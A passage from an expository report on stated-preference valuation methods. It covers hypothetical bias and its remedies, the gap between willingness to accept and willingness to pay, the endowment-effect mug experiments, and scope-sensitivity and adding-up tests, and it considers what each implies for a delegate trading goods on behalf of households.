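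It is hard to say how much the factors would differ between any two goods. In the data of Atozou and colleagues, 10% of the ratios were above 3.69 for private goods and above 4.02 for public ones, while half were below about 1.4. This spread combines differences between goods with differences between respondents, question formats and research teams. If a delegate asked the same people about two similar goods in the same way, the factors would probably be closer together. To check this, researchers would need to test stated and real payments for both goods with the same people, and compare the ratios of stated to real payments instead of the dollar amounts.

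### Whether choice experiments predict real choices

Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, chiefly conjoint analysis, overstated real WTP by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. This contradicts the advice in pricing textbooks, which often recommend conjoint analysis over direct questions because choosing between packages resembles shopping. Penn and Hu, however, whose review was not limited to consumer goods, associated choice experiments with less bias.

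Conjoint analysis may still be the better way to estimate an exchange rate. Respondents may give too little weight to cost because they are not really paying, but an error in the cost coefficient cancels out of the rate between wetlands and archives. Two separate price questions share no cost coefficient, so their errors need not cancel.

Haghani and colleagues recommend that researchers testing a choice experiment against real choices compare willingness to pay (WTP) or exchange rates rather than raw coefficients, because noisier real-world data would distort the coefficients.

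Haghani and colleagues conclude that hypothetical bias in choice experiments is undeniable, though individual studies vary. They also show that many tests have not been very realistic. Take drivers who choose between a slow free road and a fast toll road. Researchers can compare an online survey with any of the following:

- a driving simulator in which participants pay real tolls (39 studies used a benchmark this realistic)
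- set trips that participants make in their own cars (7 studies)
- routes that drivers report or knowingly let a device record (16 studies)
- routes that researchers observe without influencing the drivers, for example from mobile phone data (7 studies)

The most common benchmark for a choice experiment is another experiment with real money at stake. Haghani and colleagues defend this as a reasonable compromise because researchers have much less control in the real world. But a choice experiment can then pass the usual test without anyone knowing how well it predicts ordinary behaviour.

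Health researchers have more often used real behaviour. In *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences* (Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues, 2015), Dutch parents of newborns chose between hypothetical situations in which they might have their child vaccinated against hepatitis B. The situations varied in what parents knew about the risks, where they had heard about them, and whether their friends vaccinated. The researchers used the answers to estimate whether each parent would accept the vaccine in a realistic situation. They then offered parents the vaccine and checked the vaccination records of 247 children.

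The prediction was right for 80% of the parents. Predicting that every parent would accept the vaccine would have been right more often, because 84% of the children received it.

| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Survey predicted yes | 191 | 33 |
| Survey predicted no | 17 | 6 |

The survey identified only six of the 39 parents who did not have their child vaccinated. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.09 (1 is perfect agreement) and not statistically different from zero. Lambooij and colleagues call the prediction satisfactory for parents who accepted vaccination but not for those who refused it.

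The test was hard in some ways. Each parent made only four hypothetical choices, and individual estimates based on so few choices tend to stay close to the group's average. An ethics board also required the researchers to send extra information with the real offer, including a statement that insurance covered any harm from the study, which may have put some parents off. And when nearly everyone makes the same choice, it is difficult to do better than guessing that everyone will. An earlier study of chlamydia screening, by Mandy Ryan and Verity Watson, reported 81% agreement between stated and real choices, but that figure is just as hard to judge without the share who accepted screening.

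This is a serious weakness for a delegate that acts for individuals. Revelt and Train could predict a customer's next answer from earlier answers on the same questionnaire, but answers to the Dutch survey hardly predicted which parents would refuse a real vaccine. A delegate that relied on the Dutch survey would have represented the majority well but misrepresented most of the parents who disagreed with them.

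### Warnings, certainty questions and real consequences

In 1999, Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor introduced the cheap-talk script, the best-known warning to respondents about hypothetical bias. Before the valuation question, the interviewer explains that people in earlier surveys said they would pay more than they really did, and asks respondents to answer as if they were spending their own money. Across eight estimates that Loomis collected, the script eliminated the bias in three, reduced it in three, had no effect in one and pushed stated values below real payments in one. In some studies it worked mainly on people unfamiliar with the good.

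Researchers can also correct the answers afterwards. They ask people who vote yes to rate their certainty from 1 to 10, and count the uncertain yeses as noes. Of the ten estimates that Loomis collected, this eliminated the bias in six, reduced it in two and overcorrected in two.

Certainty questions seem to work better than warnings, but their success depends on the cut-off. Counting a "yes" as a "no" when the respondent's certainty is below about seven has matched real donations reasonably well. However, people often donate less than they would be willing to pay, so a correction that matches donations may go too far. Without real payments to compare with, researchers have little basis for choosing between a cut-off of six and one of nine. Champ and colleagues suggest reporting results for several cut-offs.

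Another remedy, in line with the theory of consequential surveys, is to make people believe that their answers count. Penn and Hu found that this reduced the gap between stated and real spending, as did cheap talk and certainty questions. They estimated that telling participants how much their honest answers mattered reduced the gap by 95%, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*.

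The effect is easiest to check when researchers know the true values. In an experiment, Yohei Mitani and Nicholas Flores assigned each participant a value for the good. Participants revealed that value when they knew they were as likely to have to pay as to get the good. When researchers don't know the true values, they often have to rely on respondents' own reports of whether they thought the survey mattered. In the Massachusetts survey, 57.4% of those who thought it did voted yes, which was slightly further from the actual result of 53.5% than the figure for all respondents. Perhaps people who liked the proposal were more inclined to believe that someone would act on the survey.

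Loomis also reports promising results from less common methods. In one experiment, having people sign an oath to answer honestly reduced or removed the bias, especially in combination with cheap talk. Asking respondents what other people would pay eliminated the bias in two laboratory experiments. The theory is that respondents exaggerate their own generosity but not that of others. But combining several remedies can push stated values below real ones.

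Across all their data, Atozou and colleagues found a mean ratio of 1.42 in comparisons that used some remedy and 2.52 in those that did not. The medians were 1.08 and 1.58. The remedies may not explain all of this difference, since teams that use them may also write better surveys, but the results suggest that a careful survey can get close to real payments.

That helps a delegate that needs dollar values, but it may not help one that needs exchange rates between goods, because remedies can work better for some goods than for others. Atozou and colleagues found them more effective for private goods than for public ones. Suppose people overstate what they would pay for both a wetland and a pair of walking boots by a factor of 1.5, and a warning removes all of the exaggeration for the boots but none for the wetland. The price of the boots is now right, but the exchange rate between the boots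 and the wetland, which was right before the warning, is now wrong.

Certainty questions may cause a similar problem. People are probably less certain about an archive they have never heard of than about a wetland they walk past every day. If researchers count uncertain yeses as noes, the archive loses more of its stated value, even if people exaggerated no more about it than about the wetland. A delegate should therefore check whether a correction changes the ratio between two goods' stated values, as well as whether it lowers them.

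### Asking again later

Repeating a survey tests its reliability and shows whether an exchange rate is likely to go out of date before a delegate uses it, but it doesn't test whether people exaggerate.

Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1997), in *Temporal Reliability of Estimates from Contingent Valuation*, repeated the Exxon Valdez survey about two years after the original. They drew a new sample of households, changed the questionnaire only slightly and kept the same four tax amounts. The share of votes for the programme did not differ significantly between the two years at any of those amounts. The lower-bound estimate of mean willingness to pay was $52.80 in 1991 and $52.81 in 1993.

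The one-cent difference makes the survey look more precise than it was. The standard errors were $2.12 for the 1991 figure and $4.08 for the 1993 figure, so a change of up to about $9 could easily have gone undetected. Prices had also risen by about 6% between the surveys, so the value fell slightly in real terms, though not by a statistically significant amount. The result is still good evidence that a carefully designed survey can give a stable average for a programme that few respondents had thought about before.

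A stable average is not evidence that any household kept the same value, because the two surveys questioned different households. If half of a community's households would give up seven archives for a wetland and the other half would give up one, the average is four. A repeated survey two years later would still find an average of four if every household had switched to the other group's rate. A delegate for the whole community could keep using the average, but a delegate that relied on a single household's earlier answers would be using the wrong rate for that household.

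To measure how stable individual values are, researchers have to go back to the same people, as some have done in the buying and selling experiments covered in the next section. To measure the stability of an exchange rate between two goods, they would also have to ask about both goods each time. If a household says it would pay $40 for the wetland and $10 for the archive, and two years later says $40 and $20, its value for the wetland looks stable, but the wetland has gone from being worth four archives to being worth two.

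## Experiments on the gap between buying and selling prices

Even in experiments with real money, people often demand at least twice as much to give up a good (WTA) as they would pay to get it (WTP). This gap matters to a delegate because every barter involves giving something up, while most surveys measure only WTP.

### What standard theory allows

A gap is not by itself a mistake, because standard theory predicts one. Suppose someone gave a household its WTA for the wetland programme in cash and then offered to sell it the wetland. The household would pay up to that whole sum, because it is indifferent between the cash and the wetland. This means that

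WTA at income y = WTP at income (y + WTA)

A household's selling price is therefore what it would pay if its income were higher by that selling price. If a little extra income hardly changes what it would pay, the two prices are nearly equal. For example, if a household with an income of $50,000 would pay $40 for the wetland, and the amount it would pay rises in proportion to its income, its selling price is $40.03. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, cite Robert Willig's 1976 work for the prediction that the two prices are nearly equal when income has so little effect.

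Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 why the gap can be much larger for something with no close substitute. A person who needs a unique cure can pay only what she can raise, but she might refuse any sum to go without it. Extra money can't buy her a replacement, so she would spend nearly all of it on the cure.

The formula also shows how strongly income would have to affect willingness to pay to produce a large gap. Suppose the household would pay $40 for the wetland but would want $131 to give it up. With $131 more income, it would have to be willing to pay $131 instead of $40, so about 70 cents of every extra dollar would go towards the wetland. This is possible in theory but hard to believe, because the household could spend the money on many other things. It is even harder to believe for a coffee mug that the shop next door sells for $6.

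### The mug experiments

Kahneman and colleagues began with 44 students in a law and economics class at Cornell University. The students first traded tokens, which the researchers would redeem for an amount that varied from student to student. Then every other student received a Cornell mug, which cost $6 at the university bookstore. For each price on a list, owners marked whether they would sell, and the others whether they would buy. The researchers set the price where supply met demand and announced the result. They repeated the market four times, then carried out the trades from one round chosen at random.

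Trade should have moved the 22 mugs to the 22 students who liked them most. The mugs went to alternate seats, so about half of those students would have started without one, and about 11 mugs should have changed hands. With tokens, the students made 33 trades over three rounds, as expected. With mugs, they made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades in the four rounds, instead of 11 each time. The median owner wanted $5.25 in every round, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75.

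The token rounds make it unlikely that the students found the forms confusing. But they might have hoped to push the price of the mugs up or down, so the researchers ran another experiment with a randomly drawn price. The median prices were $5.75 for sellers and $2.25 for buyers.

Two further experiments added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and picked between a mug and cash at each price. Choosers and sellers would both go home with either a mug or the money.

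| Median value of a mug | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students, no price tag | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students, price tag left on | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Sellers valued the mug about twice as highly as choosers did. Differences in wealth can't explain this, because a chooser who could have a mug for free was as rich as a seller who already held one.

The gap also appears when no money changes hands. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Knetsch in 1989, in which students could swap a mug for a Swiss chocolate bar or the other way round. In one class, students started with the mug, and 89% kept it. In a second, they started with the chocolate, and only 10% swapped it for the mug. In a third, they started with neither, and 56% picked the mug. Surveys of the first two classes would have found strong but opposite preferences. However,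 Ericson and Fuster (2013), in *The Endowment Effect*, point out that swaps do not show how large the effect is. If most students liked the two goods about equally, a slight attachment to whatever they held would be enough to produce these results.

### The size of the gap across studies

Reviews disagree about the average gap, partly because they cover different goods.

| Review | Coverage | WTA divided by WTP |
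|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and McConnell (2002) | Many kinds of goods | About 7 |
| Tuncel and Hammitt (2014) | Many kinds of goods | 3.28 |
| Tuncel and Hammitt (2014) | Environmental goods only | 6.23 |
| Rotteveel and colleagues (2020) | Health care, averages reported in published papers | 1.73 |
| Rotteveel and colleagues (2020) | Health care, respondents' individual answers | 1.86 |

In *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, Tuncel and Hammitt (2014) found that the gap was smaller for ordinary private goods than for public ones, and smaller when people had experience valuing the good. It was also smaller in more recent studies, a trend that changes in method only partly explain. Unlike John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell, they found that incentive-compatible questions significantly reduced the gap, but hypothetical questions and poor methods did not fully account for it.

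The health care figures come from Rotteveel, Lambooij and colleagues (2020), in *Valuing Healthcare Goods and Services*. They found only 13 papers, with ratios of selling price to buying price between 0.60 and 4.01, and obtained the individual answers from six of them. Adjusting for age, sex and income lowered the ratio in those answers from 1.86 to 1.70. Both figures leave out anyone who answered zero to either question, because the analysis used logarithms. About 10% of respondents said they would pay nothing but wanted compensation for a loss. Leaving them out was reasonable if they were protesting against having to pay for health care, but if they were sincere, the true gap is wider than 1.86.

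These ratios matter for exchange rates because they differ so much between goods. Suppose the household's WTA for a wetland is six times its WTP, but its WTA for a clinic is less than twice its WTP. The rate at which it would give up wetlands for clinics is then much further from the ratio of its two WTP answers than the rate at which it would give up clinics for wetlands.

### Why owners ask for more

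The most common explanation is loss aversion, the idea that losing something hurts more than gaining it pleases. In the simplest version, gaining a good is worth G dollars and losing it costs λG dollars, where λ is greater than one. An owner then asks for λG. A buyer who does not regard spending money as a loss offers G, so the ratio of WTA to WTP is λ. If spending also feels like a loss, the buyer offers only G/λ and the ratio is λ². The best evidence for this account is the comparison between sellers and choosers, who differed in almost nothing except that sellers owned the mug. It is unclear whether spending felt like a loss, because buyers offered nearly as much as the choosers' valuation in one experiment but much less in the other.

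Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler suspected that people misunderstood the task. Asking for more than a mug is worth to you can make sense when haggling, but when an experiment sets the price at random, it only risks missing a good sale. In *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions* (2005), they made answers anonymous and gave people paid practice at buying and selling lottery tickets before asking about mugs. Among 74 participants, the gap disappeared, and buyers offered slightly more than sellers asked.

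Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated the experiment in a reassessment with the same main title. They too found no gap for mugs, but they found a persistent gap for lottery tickets, which also appears in Plott and Zeiler's unpublished data. Plott and Zeiler (2010), in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, replied that the lottery rounds were only practice and that people had given many irrational answers in them. They said they had claimed only that mug experiments do not support loss aversion once people understand the task, not that they could remove every gap.

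Even that narrower claim is in doubt. According to Ericson and Fuster, Isoni and colleagues also found no significant gap for mugs when they ran their version of the original procedure without the extra training. They suggested that participants had spent their show-up fee more freely than their own money, which would raise buyers' offers. Winston Koh and Wei Kang Wong found that a gap returned when they left out the practice rounds, which supports Plott and Zeiler. But Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) reported in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap* that they had failed to replicate the original result. The procedure clearly affects the size of the gap, but nobody has shown that misunderstanding is the main cause.

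A related explanation is that people carry habits from ordinary bargaining into the laboratory. In *What Can I Get For It?* (2014), Pete Lunn and Mary Lunn model a seller who expects a series of offers and holds out for a good one. Suppose one person values a mug at $2 and another at $4, but both expect the same offers. Both might hold out for $5, which is 2.5 times the mug's value to the first person and 1.25 times its value to the second. Loss aversion doesn't explain this difference. Lunn and Lunn found the pattern in data from seven published experiments. Sellers who placed a relatively low value on an item asked for a larger multiple of that value, and buyers who placed a high value on it offered a smaller fraction of that value.

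If this is right, the household's asking price already includes a bargaining margin. A delegate could easily add a second one by holding out for more, and it would then turn down trades that the household would have welcomed.

Experience of real markets also seems to reduce the gap. In studies that Ericson and Fuster review, John List offered swaps to people at sports card shows. Inexperienced traders were very reluctant to swap, but the most experienced traders and dealers were not, even when the goods were mugs and chocolate bars. People who dislike losses may avoid trading, so List later paid half of a group of 60 people to trade more over six months. Their swap rate rose from 10% to more than 50%, while the rate in the other half stayed below 25%. He acknowledged that the paid traders may have guessed what he hoped to see.

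Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard produced a similar effect much faster by forcing people to trade in three practice rounds. Afterwards, people no longer favoured the item they had started with. This fits the discovered-preference hypothesis, since practice made their choices more consistent. But hardly anyone will practise trading wetlands, so a delegate should expect its principals to answer like List's inexperienced traders.

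The gap may also arise because people are unsure what a good is worth to them. Someone who thinks a mug might be worth anything from $2 to $5 can protect herself by refusing to pay more than $2 or to sell for less than $5. On this account, the gap measures her uncertainty, and neither price is her true value.

Yechiam, Ashby and Pachur (2016), in *Who's biased?*, compared buying and selling prices for lottery tickets, whose expected value anyone can calculate. Across 35 articles, selling prices were well above buying prices but closer to the expected value. This doesn't prove that sellers are more accurate, because people who dislike risk should value a ticket at less than its expected value, and two opposite errors could bring a seller to the right figure. However, sellers also ranked the tickets more accurately. At least for lotteries, then, there is no good reason to treat WTP as the default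 and assume that owners inflate the value.

### When the same person gives both prices

Most experiments ask one group to buy and another to sell, so they cannot show how any individual's two prices are related. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, a 2023 working paper by Chapman, Dean and colleagues, reports surveys that asked the same people for both prices. The researchers surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2015, questioned 1,465 of them again about six months later, and surveyed two new groups of 1,000 in 2016 and 2020. The samples were representative of the US population, and respondents' choices determined what they earned.

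In a typical question, people received a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying nothing or about $10, and chose whether to keep it or sell it at each price on a list. In a separate question, they received about $10 and chose whether to buy the same ticket at each price. The researchers randomized which question came near the start of the survey and which came near the end.

On average, people wanted 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and would pay 68% to buy it. Of the participants, 58% asked for more than they would pay, 12% gave the same price for both, and 30% asked for less than they would pay. The true share in the last group may be as low as 15%, because the price lists measured values only roughly.

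More surprisingly, Chapman and colleagues found that the two prices were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.11 after correcting for measurement error. If anything, people who would pay more for a ticket would sell it for slightly less. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because people answered consistently across the two different tickets in the survey. Those who asked a high price for one also asked a high price for the other, and the same was true of what they would pay. Both prices were also moderately stable over six months.

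Chapman and colleagues then tested whether loss aversion explained the gap. One of their three measures of loss aversion was the largest loss people would risk for an even chance of winning a fixed amount. If loss aversion caused the gap, the people who most disliked such gambles should have had the largest gaps, but they did not. Across 150 comparisons using different measures and subgroups, only 6 showed a statistically significant positive relationship, while 20 showed a negative one.

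Other studies have had mixed results. Dietmar Fehr and Dorothea Kübler also found no link between the gap and loss aversion in a representative German sample. Simon Gächter, Eric Johnson and Andreas Herrmann did find one for a physical object, as did Mark Dean and Pietro Ortoleva for lotteries among students at Brown University. The results may differ because the studies had different kinds of participants. Among the 5% of Chapman and colleagues' respondents with the highest scores on a short IQ test, the correlation between WTA and WTP was 0.32. In five earlier experiments with 790 people in total, it was 0.13. Even these correlations are low for two prices that should be nearly identical under standard theory.

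This is a problem for a delegate that has only WTP answers and uses a correction factor to estimate WTA. In these surveys, the factor for the whole group would be 90 / 68, or about 1.32. Suppose one person would pay $2 for a ticket with an expected value of $5, and another would pay $4. Multiplying by 1.32 gives selling prices of about $2.65 and $5.29. But if people's buying prices don't predict their selling prices, the best guess for both is the group's average selling price of $4.50. The factor is therefore wrong for both people, even though it is right on average. It also moves the estimate in the wrong direction for anyone who would sell for less than they would pay.

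The result may be less extreme for wetlands. *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated* (2017), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of someone with a food allergy, who would pay little for the food and also sell it for little. People probably differ more in how much they care about wetlands than in how they value a 50% chance of $10, and those differences should affect both prices. Until someone measures this, a delegate would be safer asking each principal about gains and losses separately.

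### What the gap does to barter

The invented household would pay $40 for a wetland and $10 for an archive. If its WTA is 3.28 times its WTP for both goods, it would want $131.20 to give up a wetland and $32.80 to give up an archive.

| The household starts with | Proposed trade | Calculation | Rate it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wetland | Give up the wetland for archives | 131.20 / 10 | At least 13.1 archives |
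| Archives | Give up archives for a wetland | 40 / 32.80 | At most 1.2 archives |

The two rates differ by a factor of 10.8 (3.28 squared) because the gap applies once to each good. Which rate applies depends on which good the household starts with, because that is the one it would lose. The household's WTP answers imply a rate of four archives to a wetland, but it would refuse to trade in either direction at that rate.

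The gap between buying and selling prices can prevent trades even between people with quite different values. Suppose a neighbour owns several archives and would pay twice as much for a wetland as this household would, but the same for an archive. Based on willingness to pay (WTP) alone, the neighbour would give up to eight archives for a wetland and the household would accept any number above four, so a swap at six would suit both. With the gap, the household wants 13 archives for its wetland and the neighbour offers only 2.4. They would trade only if the neighbour's WTP for a wetland relative to an archive were at least 10.8 times the household's.

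The range from 1.2 to 13 assumes that an average from many studies applies to one household, that the same ratio holds for both goods, and that the thirteenth archive is worth as much to the household as the first. Using the environmental ratio of 6.23 for the wetland would raise the upper end to about 25 archives. If the thirteenth archive is worth less than the first, the household would need more than 13, and perhaps no number would be enough.

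The range also assumes that none of the gap comes from reluctance to spend money. Nobody pays money in a barter, so any such reluctance should have no effect there. Suppose that loss aversion applies equally to goods and money, so that the ratio of 3.28 is λ² and λ is about 1.8. The range for a swap then shrinks to between 2.2 and 7.2 archives, because the household would want 1.8 times the neutral rate of four archives to give up a wetland, and would give up four divided by 1.8 to gain one. A delegate could check whether reluctance to spend contributes to the gap by adding choosers' questions, such as whether people would rather receive a new wetland or $60, and comparing the answers with what they would pay.

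The starting point may also depend on what people expect to have, not only on what they legally own. Ericson and Fuster gave students a mug and told some that they had a 10% chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen, and others that they had a 90% chance. Only 23% of those with the 10% chance wanted to swap if allowed, compared with 57% of those with the 90% chance. A household that has heard for years that the government will restore its wetland may therefore see cancelling the plan as a loss. If the delegate goes by what the household owns today, it might give up the plan in exchange for two archives when the household would have wanted 13.

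## Tests of whether stated value grows with the size of the good

A household that demands 13 archives for its wetland has to judge what 13 archives are worth to it, which it cannot work out from the value of one alone. Surveys should be able to measure how value grows with quantity. But in some well-known surveys, people offered to pay about the same for a small amount of a good as for a hundred times as much. Critics concluded that the answers did not measure economic value at all, and economists have argued since about how common the problem is and what causes it.

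### Detectable and plausible differences

Researchers usually test scope sensitivity with a split sample. One group values a small amount of the good, another values a larger amount, and researchers compare the averages. They can also run an internal test, which asks the same people about both amounts. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, reports that people almost always offer more for the larger amount in internal tests. Critics reply that anyone who sees both amounts knows that more ought to cost more, and may raise the second answer just to be consistent.

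That cannot explain every result. Carson describes a survey by Michael Hanemann about raising the water level of Mono Lake in California in three steps. Respondents valued the second step more than the first, but they valued the third much less than either, even though it meant buying more water. The third step would have toppled many of the mineral towers the lake is famous for.

A split-sample test can show that two averages differ by more than chance would explain, but not that the difference is a sensible size. Suppose one group would pay $40 on average for one wetland and another would pay $42 for a hundred. If each average has a standard error of 50 cents, the $2 difference is statistically significant, but few people would believe that the other 99 wetlands are worth $2. If the second group would instead pay $80 and each standard error is $20, the test finds no significant difference,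 although the value may well have doubled. The NOAA panel asked for "adequate" responsiveness to size, which suggests that statistical significance alone is not enough.

### Birds, rescue equipment and wilderness

The most famous failure is a survey that William Desvousges and his team ran in Atlanta shopping malls for Exxon. They asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. One group read that the programme would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

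The questionnaire also described these numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so respondents who thought in percentages may have seen little difference. After trimming the extreme answers, Carson found a significant relationship between value and the percentage saved. He still concedes that anyone who trusts quick shopping-mall surveys should count this survey as evidence of insensitivity.

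David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. The average stated values for the three amounts of the good were $84, $62 and $122. Schkade and Payne found no significant difference between them. Carson objects that their test ignored the order of the three amounts, and that two answers of $1,000 or more distorted the averages. Without those two answers, the averages were $54, $62 and $88. Removing answers after seeing the results is risky, but averages from fewer than 30 people per group are weak evidence when one person can move them by $30.

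Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch tested nested goods, where each good is part of a larger one. In a short telephone survey published in 1992, they asked one group how much they would pay for environmental services, then how much of that amount should go to disaster preparedness, and then how much of that share should go to rescue equipment and personnel. A second group started with disaster preparedness, and a third heard only about rescue equipment and personnel.

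| Mean WTP (median in brackets) | Started with environmental services | Started with disaster preparedness | Asked only about rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 ($50) | not asked | not asked |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 ($10) | $152 ($50) | not asked |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 ($1) | $75 ($16) | $123 ($25) |

The scope test compares the average first answers in the three groups, which were $136 for environmental services, $152 for disaster preparedness and $123 for rescue alone. These averages did not differ significantly. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. Carson points out that people who heard only "environmental services" had little reason to think this included disaster preparedness. The averages for disaster preparedness and rescue alone differ in the expected direction,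 but with about 75 people in each group, only a very large difference would have been significant.

The drop in the value of rescue from $123 to $14 is a different effect, which comes from asking about the same good later in a sequence, as in the Chicago air pollution surveys. Economic theory predicts some decline in that case.

Kahneman claimed that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small region. Textbooks repeated this, but Carson read the values off Kahneman's published graph and found that people would pay about 50% more for the whole province. Kahneman had not published a statistical test.

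Peter Diamond and colleagues asked about protecting three wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres from logging, and found no significant difference in value. As with the bird survey, their test did not use the order of the sizes. Carson and Nicholas Flores reanalysed the data and found that value rose significantly with acreage. Diamond's team also found that people would pay an average of $29 to protect one large area alone, which made up about a tenth of the region's total wilderness acreage, and $79 to protect all 57 areas.

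### Surveys that did find sensitivity

Carson lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups, asked about different amounts of a good, gave significantly different values. Nineteen of these studies covered goods with substantial passive-use value. He blames most failures to find such differences on small samples, vague descriptions, and telephone or shopping-mall surveys that did not hold people's attention. In two cases, researchers found no sensitivity to amount at first, but found it after rewriting their descriptions.

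His list does not show how often surveys fail, because it includes only studies that found sensitivity. It also counts the wilderness survey and the think-aloud survey as successes because of the reanalyses. Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001), in *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, counted 22 tests in Carson's review, of which four failed and two had mixed results. They remark that a theory of gravity would be in trouble if its predictions failed one time in five.

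The best-designed test in this group is a survey that Carson and colleagues carried out in people's homes in California in 1994. Two industrial pollutants, DDT and PCBs, had harmed wildlife off the coast. Interviewers told 1,857 people that two species of fish and two of birds, including bald eagles, would take 50 years to recover, and that a programme could cut this to five. They told another 953 people about only the two fish species, which would take 15 years to recover without the programme and five with it. At a cost of $10, 56% voted for the larger programme and 36% for the smaller one. At $215, 22% and 11% did. The lower-bound estimates of mean willingness to pay were $63.24 for the larger programme and $34.02 for the smaller one, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

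This result is strong evidence that people notice what they are paying for. However, the programmes differed in the number of species, the kind of species and the years saved, so we don't know how much of the extra $29 was for the programme's size and how much was for eagles.

### Scope elasticity

Scope elasticity measures how strongly value responds to size. It is roughly the percentage increase in WTP for a 1% increase in the amount of the good. For two amounts that are far apart, the formula is

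elasticity = ln(WTP for larger amount / WTP for smaller amount) / ln(larger amount / smaller amount)

For the bird survey, the elasticity is ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000) = 0.095 / 4.605, or about 0.02. At an elasticity of one, value is proportional to quantity, so 100 times as many birds are worth 100 times as much. At 0.5 they are worth 100^0.5 = 10 times as much, and at 0.2 they are worth 100^0.2 ≈ 2.5 times as much.

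| Survey | Increase in size | Increase in mean WTP | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, shopping malls | 100 times | 1.1 times | 0.02 |
| Birds, thinking aloud | 100 times | 1.4 times | 0.08 |
| Wilderness, one area or all 57 | About 10 times | 2.8 times | 0.44 |
| California, counting species | 2 times | 1.9 times | 0.89 |
| California, counting species and years saved | 9 times | 1.9 times | 0.28 |

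The two California figures come from the same answers, but with different measures of size. The larger programme is twice as big if size is the number of species, and nine times as big if it is the number of species multiplied by the years saved (4 × 45 against 2 × 10). A delegate that used the elasticity of 0.89 to value extra years would be applying it to something the survey had not measured.

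Researchers disagree on how high the elasticity should be. Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, reviewed 111 studies and used 0.2 and 0.5 as possible thresholds for an adequate response. Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, expects elasticities between zero and one but sees no objective basis for either threshold. He is right that theory does not supply a threshold, because a person may sincerely value a second wetland at almost nothing. Smith and Osborne (1996), in *Do Contingent Valuation Estimates Pass a Scope Test*, found that the response researchers should expect depends heavily on assumptions about preferences.

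Choice experiments can hide the problem if their model assumes that every unit is worth the same. In the model of the invented household, each wetland was worth 0.8 units of utility, or $40, so ten were automatically worth $400 and the elasticity was exactly one, whatever respondents thought. To measure the elasticity, researchers have to estimate a separate coefficient for each quantity. If the coefficients were 0.8 for one wetland and 1.4 for ten, with the cost coefficient still at 0.02, the values would be $40 and $70 and the elasticity would be 0.24. This is still an internal test, because each respondent sees several quantities. Burrows and colleagues left such tests out of their review because respondents may just be keeping their answers consistent.

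### The adding-up test

Theory doesn't fix the right elasticity, but it does make an exact prediction about the parts of a package. Write v(0, 0, y) for a household's wellbeing with neither a wetland nor an archive programme and income y. If it would pay W₁ for the wetland, and then W₂ for the archive after getting the wetland and paying for it,

v(0, 0, y) = v(1, 0, y − W₁) = v(1, 1, y − W₁ − W₂)

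The household is therefore indifferent between having neither programme and having both at a cost of W₁ + W₂. That sum must equal its WTP for the package, however quickly the value of extra programmes falls. The household whose successive archives were worth $10, $8, $6 and $4 should pay $28 for a package of four. If researchers value each archive as though it were the first, they get a total of $40, even if neither they nor the household has made a mistake.

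Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, argued that most scope tests could not show whether stated value grew enough with the size of the good. They found only three studies that allowed a judgement, and considered the growth too small in all three. One was a survey about water pollution in Oklahoma that had passed the ordinary scope test. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, who had conducted that survey, objected in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016) that it had been misinterpreted.

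Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, adapted the Oklahoma questionnaire to run the test. Different groups voted on the whole clean-up or on one of four successive parts of it. Using the Turnbull estimator, they found that people would pay about $200 for the whole but a total of about $610 for the four parts. They concluded that either the survey had not elicited truthful answers or people's preferences did not fit standard theory.

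Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality"*, objected to the test's design because a proper test has to tell people that they have already received and paid for the earlier parts. Otherwise they may value each part as if it came first, and the values of the parts should add up to more than the value of the whole. He also objected to the data, which came from a small online panel of volunteers. In every group, support rose at least once when the cost rose. Whitehead then applied other estimators to the same votes.

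| Estimator | Whole | Sum of the four parts | Statistically different, according to Whitehead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnbull mean | $201 | $610 | Yes |
| Logit mean, negative values allowed | About $250 | About $420 | No |
| Logit mean, positive values only | $434 | $1,114 | Yes |
| Median, using the logarithm of cost | About $200 | About $360 | No |

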